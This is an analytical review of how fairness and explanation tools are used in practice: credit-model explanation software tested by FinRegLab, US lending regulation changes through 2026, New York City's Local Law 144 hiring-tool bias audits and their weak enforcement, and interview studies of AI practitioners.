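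Cannavale and colleagues report that functions that measure bias stayed in the code for a median of about 620 days, compared with 140 days for functions that reduce it. This is weak evidence of lasting use. By the study's own dates, 17 of the 20 projects had less than six months between their first and last recorded changes, so 620 days can't describe a typical project. If developers never removed a function, the researchers counted it as present until the project's last change. A team that abandoned its project would look the same as one that kept its fairness test on purpose. The code also doesn't show how often anyone ran the test or read the result.

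The search covered only public code, and most companies keep theirs private. It also missed functions that developers had renamed on import. The 20 projects therefore cannot be used to estimate how many companies use the toolkits. The download figures from Watkins and colleagues may also be a poor measure of company use, because much of the public use the search found was for research and teaching.

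Teams that measure bias without using the toolkit's remedies may still respond to a bad result by collecting better data or dropping the model, neither of which would appear as a toolkit function. But developers normally write a short note with each code change, and in the 128 changes that involved a fairness toolkit, fewer than 5% of the notes used words such as "debias" or "repair". The notes seldom explained why the developers had chosen a measure or a threshold. Someone who inherited one of these projects could see that it had a fairness test, but would have trouble finding out whether anyone had acted on the results.

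## Product tests: explanation and fairness software for lenders

A practitioner can misread an accurate chart, but the chart may also be wrong. American lenders have a stronger incentive than most buyers to check for errors, because the law requires them to give reasons for their decisions. Explanation products intended for these lenders have also undergone an unusually detailed public test.

### Why lenders buy explanation software

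A lender that rejects an applicant, or offers worse terms because of something in a credit report, must send an *adverse action notice* with the principal reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, discourages lenders from listing more than four reasons and doesn't prescribe a method for finding them.

Lenders must also avoid unlawful discrimination. For decades this included disparate impact, so a lender whose model disadvantaged a protected group was supposed to look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that served the business about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

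Banks also have to manage *model risk*, the danger of losing money or breaking the law because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve expected banks to have their models checked by people who hadn't built them.

All of this is fairly easy with a short formula and much harder with a model that has hundreds of inputs. Several companies now sell software for the harder case. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, tested it with two Stanford business professors and published results in April 2022 and an update in July 2023. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, evaluated products from Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They added their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy the model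 loses. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre, both of which have an interest in wider use of such models.

### Ten models of credit card default

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus. The researchers sampled about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and used roughly half for training and half for testing. The models predicted whether someone would go bankrupt, fall seriously behind on any card or have a card debt written off within two years of getting the new card. In the test data, at least one of these happened to about 15% of people with a known outcome.

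About 38% of the applicants in the sample had no known outcome, mostly because lenders had rejected them. The companies that built models left these people out of the training data, so their models learned only from applicants whom earlier lenders had accepted. A lender, however, would use such a model on everyone who applied.

The researchers built four models, and four of the companies contributed six more. The accuracy score below is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so random guessing would score 0.5.

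| Model | Features | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Six company models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

One company's model used only 20 features and a design meant to be easier to interpret. Every company model scored at least 0.844, so this one beat both simple models and trailed the best by at most 0.027. A large lender might still want the higher score, but the interpretable model gives up much less than the comparison with logistic regression suggests.

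### Testing an explanation without an answer key

Blattner and Spiess measured each tool's *fidelity*, which is how reliably it identifies features that matter to the model. They compared the features the tool chose with features picked at random and with features closely correlated with its choices. They couldn't check the tools' explanations directly because nobody knew the true reasons behind each prediction.

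Suppose a model gives an applicant a 40% risk of default, a tool lists four features as the main causes, and improving those four lowers the risk to 20%. This is good evidence for the tool if improving four random features only lowers the risk to 38%, but poor evidence if it lowers the risk to 21%. Comparing the listed features with correlated ones is a tougher test. If the model relies on the balance someone owes and the tool lists the credit limit instead, improving the credit limit might lower the risk much more than improving a random feature, but less than improving the balance.

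The researchers adapted the test to each of the lender's legal tasks.

| Task | What the tool had to find | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection letters | Features behind one person's rejection | Did the model also reject people with similar values? Did better values lower the predicted risk? |
| Discrimination | Features behind a gap between groups | Did the gap shrink when both groups had the same spread of values? |
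| Model validation | Features behind the model's overall behaviour | Did they account for changes in its predictions on data from another period? |

On every task, some tools passed and others did no better than correlated or even random features. No tool was best at everything. The good tools described both simple and complex models well and the bad ones described both poorly, but the gap between the best and worst was larger for complex models. Choosing the right software therefore matters more when a bank moves from a simple model to a complex one.

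These results rank tools against each other and against a benchmark, but they can't prove that a listed feature was the most important cause of a rejection.

Blattner and Spiess also anonymized the vendors and changed their labels from one part of the study to the next. Vendors might not have taken part otherwise, but lenders who read the study learn only that some products on the market performed no better than chance, not which ones. Lenders can run the tests themselves, however. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, a summary of the project's policy findings, lists among the main results that lenders can evaluate explanation tools systematically without knowing the true explanations.

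### Where the tools agreed

The study's second measure was *consistency*, or how often different tools picked the same features for the same model. High-fidelity tools mostly agreed with each other, and low-fidelity tools were more likely to give conflicting results.

Even good tools disagreed more about complex models, largely because those models split information into finer pieces. A simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one might have separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If one tool picks the 30-day feature and another picks the 60-day feature, they seem to disagree even though both identify late mortgage payments. Most disagreements between high-fidelity tools disappeared once the researchers grouped related features.

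This is more encouraging than the interviews, where data scientists described frequent conflicts between methods. Some of those conflicts probably came from comparing a good tool with a bad one, or from treating near-duplicates as different reasons. Agreement isn't always desirable, though. Blattner and Spiess point out that nobody would want a good tool to agree with one that picks features at random. Regulation B doesn't require agreement either, since lenders may use different methods that may produce different reasons.

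### Finding a less discriminatory model

Blattner and Spiess's third measure, *usability*, was whether the information helps someone do what a regulation intends. For discrimination, that meant producing a fairer model.

Lenders have traditionally looked for the features that contribute most to a gap between groups, then dropped or altered those features. A workshop paper by Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), which has the same title as the main study, compares this approach with newer methods. Four of the seven companies recommended ways to make the models fairer, and the research team added a method of its own.

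Two of the responses dropped the features that explanation software had linked most closely to the disparities. Fairness did not improve significantly, and the models became much less accurate. The remaining features probably carried much of the same information about race, but not all of the dropped features' information about default.

Automated searches did better. The research team trained models to minimise:

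prediction error + w × gap between the groups' scores

Setting w to zero produces the most accurate model, whatever its gap. Raising w produces models with smaller gaps but usually larger errors, and the lender can choose among them. Another method added *adversarial debiasing*, in which a second program tries to guess people's group from the model's output and training penalises the model whenever the guess is right. A third approach searched many combinations of features and settings without using race, so that a separate compliance team could then compare the resulting models.

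The automated methods also worked on a second dataset with a different mix of applicants. The best method depended on the type of model and the measure of fairness.

These results weaken the earlier criticism of products such as IBM's AutoAI, which search for a fairer model without anyone finding out what caused the bias. Here, people who acted on the apparent cause did worse than software that only searched. But the workshop paper's fairness measures included the impact ratio and the difference in average scores between groups, and neither shows whether creditworthy applicants benefit. The researchers also had to infer race and ethnicity from names and locations, so every measured gap between groups is an estimate.

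### From a faithful attribution to a useful reason

Software can identify exactly what drove a rejection without showing the applicant what to do about it. An applicant rejected mainly for a short credit history can only wait, but one rejected mainly for using 90% of their available credit can pay some of it off. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the facts behind its decision, but not to explain the model's rules or even say whether a figure was too high or too low.

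A reason that offers no way to improve can still be useful, because adverse action notices are also meant to help people correct mistakes in their credit reports. An applicant can't undo a default from three years ago, but if the default was somebody else's, an accurate notice shows them what to dispute.

To explain a decision to an applicant, a lender first has to turn the model's features into words. A feature might be the logarithm of a balance, or a marker for an unusually large value, and most applicants would learn nothing from either in a letter. Lenders therefore group features under broader reasons, which can change the order of the reasons even though both the grouped and ungrouped lists are faithful to the model. Suppose late payments of 30, 60 and 90 days each add 2 points to someone's risk, and heavy credit use adds 3. Credit use comes first if each feature is listed separately,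 but late payments come first if they are grouped, because together they add 6 points.

Blattner and Spiess couldn't test this translation because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features. Their fidelity results therefore apply to the information used to write a rejection letter, not to the letter itself.

### Zest AI's defence of its method

Zest AI sells credit models and was one of the seven vendors in the study. Its white paper for potential customers, *Model Explainability* (2025), argues that methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, are "the only defensible way" to explain how machine learning models make decisions. It rejects LIME because LIME explains an approximation of the model. It also rejects "drop one", which changes one feature at a time and so misses features that matter only in combination.

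The independent study partly supports this. Zest AI quotes the 2022 edition as finding that the high-fidelity tools for rejection reasons all used a version of SHAP, and reports that LIME performed badly. The company acknowledges that some other uses of Shapley values also performed badly. The study is some evidence for the general approach, but it doesn't prove that Zest AI's product works, because the company uses its own extensions of SHAP and the published results don't show which vendor earned which score.

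Zest AI therefore offers its own test. In its example, a lender rejects an applicant called Marie because of recent delinquencies, and the model puts her risk of default at 58%. The company replaces her delinquency figures with those of approved borrowers and runs the model again. Her risk falls to 27%, and delinquencies are no longer among her top reasons, so the company considers them a valid reason for the rejection.

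It reports averages for eight reasons on one of its real models. Replacing the figures behind "credit limit amount" improved scores by 53% and moved that reason down 16 places. The weakest result was for overdue payments on collection accounts, where scores improved by 15% and the reason fell five places.

This test goes further than the FinRegLab study because it tests the grouped reasons that a letter would contain. It is also easier to pass, because giving a rejected applicant an approved borrower's figures tends to improve the score whichever reason the company chooses, and almost any method will then assign less blame to that reason. Zest AI gives no comparison with random or correlated reasons, so a reader can't tell whether 15% is good. The test also changes one reason at a time, much as "drop one" does, so it can fail a valid reason when another problem is enough by itself to get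 the applicant rejected.

Zest AI's case against interpretable models is weaker. The company correctly says that lenders use computers to work out reasons even for simple models. It also claims that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", but the 20-feature model in the study is at least a partial counterexample. Zest AI says that switching to its kind of model has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% at the same level of risk, but it doesn't publish the data behind that figure.

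### The rules in late 2026

The legal pressure that created this market has eased since the study. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular about relying on the sample reasons in official forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

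A lender that sends inaccurate reasons can still break the law, because the duty to give accurate ones comes from the statute and Regulation B rather than from the circular. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, and *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, notes that the bureau did not dispute their content. But lenders no longer have the bureau's official account of how the law applies to AI.

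The change to discrimination rules goes further. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect in July, the Act no longer covers practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. Lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The bureau argued that the statute has no language about effects, and that fear of liability could push lenders to consider race. The rule did not change the section on adverse action notices.

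Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The CFPB's rule is likely to affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans most. FinRegLab tested less discriminatory models on credit cards, so it measured how well software could meet a federal duty that the CFPB has since removed for that product.

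Both sides have gone to court. Two organisations sued in October to overturn the federal rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A month earlier, the Mortgage Bankers Association had asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender could reasonably keep its testing software until the courts decide.

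Bank regulators have also loosened their guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and wants each bank to fit its checks to its size and the risks of its models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* explains that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may criticise a bank whose weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

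The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning models, such as those in the FinRegLab study, but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a bank's credit model but not to a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

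### Why lending may be a favourable case

FinRegLab chose consumer credit partly because federal rules force lenders to deal with transparency earlier and more thoroughly than other companies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) and SR 11-7 (2011) came before the explanation tools LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). When the tools appeared, a large bank already had people whose job was to challenge its models, examiners who might ask what those people had found, and a legal use for the results. An employer that buys the same software to screen CVs may have none of these. The rules also cover lenders unevenly, and FinRegLab lists the oversight of nonbank lenders among the unsettled questions.

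Credit models are also easier to test than chatbots. A credit model takes a table of figures and produces one score, so researchers can improve a few figures and see how the score changes. Within two years, the lender knows which of its borrowers defaulted.

The study had advantages that an ordinary customer would lack. The vendors knew researchers would examine their work, and several performed tasks they didn't normally offer to clients. Specialists analysed the output, so the study doesn't show whether a bank's own staff would have noticed a fault. The hidden feature names put the tools at a disadvantage, because they kept the vendors from using much of their knowledge of credit.

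The changes of 2026 may show how much of lenders' testing depended on legal pressure. Lenders still have a financial reason to check accuracy, because they lose money when a model predicts defaults poorly. But their reasons to look for a less discriminatory credit card model are now much weaker, except where state law still requires them to consider unequal effects.

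## Public records: New York City's required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Federal rules gave lenders reasons to test their models but did not make them publish the results. Because the New York summaries are public, outsiders can see what employers do with a fairness measure when the law makes them use one.

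### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort people who have applied for a job or are being considered for promotion. Software counts even if it only decides an earlier step, such as who gets an interview. The job must be at an office in New York City at least part of the time or, if it is fully remote, be associated with one.

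The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors are independent only if they had no part in making, selling or using the tool, don't work for the employer or the vendor, and have no significant financial interest in either. Auditors don't need the city's approval, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor can arrange an audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for ensuring that the audit is done. The employer or the vendor can therefore choose the auditor, even though they have the most to lose from a bad result.

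If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from the selection rates. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does this for sex, race or ethnicity, and every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, one audit can contain 23 ratios.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid conclusions from tiny samples, but a percentage is a poor way to do it. The auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people in a file of 100,000 applicants, but not a group of four in one of DCWP's own examples, which has 168 applicants. The employer must still publish an excluded group's size and rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

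The published summary must also include the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date the employer started using the tool. Employers must tell city residents at least ten business days in advance that they will use the tool and which qualifications it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

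The law has no pass mark, and an employer with a poor result doesn't have to change anything. In DCWP's example of an audit of a "culture fit" score, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool, unless a separate discrimination law stopped it. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could account for much of the gap, but the law doesn't require anyone to test whether it does.

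### How an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply

The law applies only to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP listed three situations that qualify: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of the third, in which recruiters choose ten people to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

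This definition produces odd results. If software counts for 34% of an applicant's score and two interviewers count for 33% each, the employer needs an audit. If the software and one interviewer count for 50% each, the employer apparently doesn't, because the software doesn't outweigh the interviewer. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) also said the rule seemed to permit unaudited tools outside the three situations.

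The official weight may also understate how much the software matters. Suppose an interviewer gives almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the software's scores are spread from 0 to 10. If each score counts for half of the total, the employer could truthfully say that it gives both equal weight, even though the software determines most of the ranking.

The law doesn't require an audit of a program that searches a résumé database and invites people to apply, because those people haven't applied for a specific job yet. If the program invites far more men than women, the audit of a later screening tool won't show that.

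### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports a search for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a determined job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In October and November 2023, the students searched company websites and profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They saved anything that might be relevant, and the researchers checked it.

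| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the requirements. The sample probably overstated compliance, because it came from a list that deliberately included employers the researchers already knew had published audits. The rest of the list was mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

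It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know this. They list seven reasons why an outsider might find nothing. Under the city's rule, these would have different legal consequences:

| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It uses such software but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
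| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents where the students couldn't find them | Possibly, because the rule requires a conspicuous place |

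The researchers call this situation *null compliance*. They can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, because they don't know how many employers use a covered tool.

They also emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the search had missed. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools, but the law still applies if the software outweighs every other factor.

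Job seekers were supposed to use these documents to decide whether to apply. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. None of the audits included enough explanation of its figures to help a job seeker make that decision.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so they searched the websites of employers and auditors, used search engines, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. They saved permanent copies after noticing that new audits often replaced old ones at the same web address. After hundreds of hours, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, since some reports covered several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an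 audit.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Employers that use the same tool may combine their records, and an employer using the tool for the first time may rely entirely on other companies' data. Combining records can hide a problem at one company. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth selects 50 men but only 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.94 in the combined records but 0.4 at the tenth employer. Gerchick and her co-authors often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that had posted it. Several companies' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results.

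Another 16% of reports used *test data*, which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. DCWP required only an explanation of where the test data came from. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will produce ratios close to 1.0 for any large groups, however biased the tool is, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

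In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers who tested credit models inferred such missing information, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids auditors to do so.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. If a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

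s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

DCWP's example of a résumé-screening audit shows how much missing demographic data can affect the result. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

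On this basis, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, 28% could have been below 0.8. In DCWP's example, that assumption gives a range of 0.77 to 0.94, so the audit still couldn't show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

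The ratios also depend on the median, which few employers would use as a cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

Many reports also had basic omissions or errors. The law requires the date when the employer started using the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which shouldn't be possible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate.

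The two studies' results are compatible. Wright and colleagues counted nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and her co-authors found at least one in 53% of audits. If half of all audits had one low ratio among 23, only about 2% of all ratios would be low. With so many comparisons, some of them between very small groups, a single low ratio could easily be due to chance. A low ratio is still worth investigating, and a high ratio doesn't make a tool trustworthy if the data behind it are random or incomplete.

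Some companies claimed much more than this. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic information was missing, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool.

### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe its findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the same main figures.

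DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

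The city had taken the 32 companies from lists by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published something, so this review could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In one case, according to Timko and Schmidt, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the test calls were also not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants would also have trouble knowing they had grounds to complain, since an employer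 that ignores the law may not mention its software.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audit deadline, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

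### What changed in 2026

The rules for employers appear unchanged since 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's official page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still gave July 5, 2023, as the date enforcement "will begin". New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the hiring and work of city employees, but adds no duties for private employers.

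Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of DCWP, which enforces Local Law 144, early in the year, after the reply to the Comptroller. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine described an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement, but so are the city's consumer laws, and much of DCWP's early work under Levine has concerned prices and subscriptions.

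### Why the law has achieved so little

The published audits reveal little about whether a tool is fair because the impact ratio they report doesn't account for who was qualified. If the city adopted a measure that did, that wouldn't fix the shortage of audits, since an employer that considered itself outside the law would still publish nothing.

The law's narrow scope is a better explanation for the missing audits, given that 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them. But only 26 of the 391 employers replied, and some of the 23 may not use such tools. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it carries. The city could then check the software to tell whether an employer needed an audit, instead of reconstructing how its recruiters made decisions.

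Weak enforcement made the scope problem worse. Wright and colleagues believed that the city could not investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. In 2025, two years after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action against any employer. An employer that called itself exempt for a doubtful reason therefore had little cause to fear a challenge. If it had published an audit, probably no one would have questioned that either, much as American judges once accepted employers' anti-discrimination policies without asking whether they worked.

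Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private, because a low ratio could help someone who sued them for discrimination. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit could cost more and seemed more likely than a fine. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool. Many companies published low ratios anyway, which appeared in about half of the audits that Gerchick and her colleagues collected.

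The law's scope and the lack of enforcement were probably the main reasons employers didn't post audits on their websites, because employers who feared lawsuits could withhold them at little risk. Stricter enforcement alone would produce more audits but not better ones, since an employer can obey the rule with pooled records or poor test data. A public register, which both groups of researchers recommend in some form, would at least show which employers had stopped publishing. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The employers behind the other 12 may have dropped the tool, decided that they were exempt, or ignored the law.

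### How employers and vendors responded

The law created business for auditors. Eleven firms produced the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, accounted for more than half. Within a month of enforcement starting, five software vendors had published audits although the law didn't require them to, presumably because their customers needed one. This market rewards auditors who can produce the required table cheaply. An employer that dislikes a result can also look for another auditor, a risk the researchers call "opinion shopping".

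Some evidence suggests that employers changed how they hire. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be to make employers discuss what their software does and whether they need it.

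None of this shows that an employer found a biased tool through an audit and corrected it. Few reports give a version number, and many changed the period their data covered from one year to the next, so a better ratio in 2024 could reflect a different set of applicants rather than a better tool. It is equally hard to tell whether applicants benefited when an employer stopped using its software, because human recruiters then made the decisions, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish ratios for recruiters' decisions.

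## Reports from inside companies: interviews and surveys

New York's audits show what employers published, but not what their staff did when they first saw the results. Most of what researchers know about that comes from asking people who work on AI. In a 2026 review of 161 such studies, Deng and colleagues found that companies have hired specialists and adopted more tools since 2019, but that the specialists still often lack the time, training and authority to act on what they learn.

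### How the reviewers chose their studies

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for words such as "fairness", "safety" and "interview". They then searched databases in other fields and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that reported empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry. They found none from 2018, two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

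The 106 interview studies had an average of 27 participants. Twenty-eight studies used surveys, and some studies combined methods. Only three studies involved observing and questioning people as they worked, and two used controlled experiments. An interviewee describing a fairness test may give the procedure in the company's policy rather than what happened before the last launch. Complaints can also be unreliable, since a specialist who wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress how small the current one is.

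Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells some of the tools that practitioners use. All nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own field. They don't seem to have been lenient toward companies, though, since much of the review describes companies failing to support the work.

The studies also come mostly from a few countries. Only nine included participants from Asia, while 62 included participants from Europe, including the United Kingdom. The American share is unclear because the review gives two different figures, about 80% of studies and 38%. Location affects the answers. In one comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions.

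Most of the studies are about models that predict or classify, and the reviewers don't know how far the findings apply to companies that build generative AI. They recommend studying OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where development is faster and the possible harms are larger.

### What practitioners say has changed

For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019), an early study of company practice, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 more. Three of the researchers also worked on the 2026 review. In the 2019 study and other early ones, fairness testing usually depended on one employee who cared about it. Developers found biases by accident or began checking after talking with a colleague, and some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems.

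Studies since 2023 describe more organised practices. Some companies have their own testing procedures, and some teams look for bias in the training data before they build a model. User researchers, who study how people use a product, now contribute to fairness tests. For some employees, documenting a model's evaluation well counts towards their performance targets.

In a 2025 interview study by Habiba and colleagues, practitioners also adapted SHAP and LIME explanations by selecting the features and outputs that mattered most to the recipient. This probably makes explanations easier to read, but it gives practitioners another chance to leave out something important. For example, a claims manager who sees only the five features that a data scientist considers relevant won't notice that the model depends heavily on a sixth.

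Some of the apparent progress may come from a change in whom researchers interviewed. Many early studies recruited ordinary developers and showed them a toolkit for the first time, while several later ones recruited specialists. For example, the reviewers cite *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025) as evidence that many fairness specialists have built dedicated testing procedures. That study interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry, so it can show how experts work but not how many companies employ them.

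A study of people in more ordinary technical jobs found much less testing. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) describes interviews with 26 practitioners, including engineers and researchers in Asia and Africa. Twelve reported little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 used ordinary performance measures instead. Only three used explicit fairness metrics.

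Ordinary performance measures are a poor substitute because a small group barely affects them. If 95% of applicants belong to one group, a model that is correct for 92% of them but only 52% of everyone else still has an overall accuracy of 90%.

Repeat interviews avoid some of the recruitment problem. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to the 2026 review, Vaast interviewed 26 people in both rounds, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. People with different amounts of experience in responsible AI agreed.

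These were the same people, so a change of sample can't explain their answers. However, if the 55 interviews in 2020 were with 55 different people, more than half of them did not take part again. Anyone who had left the industry in frustration would have been hard to reach.

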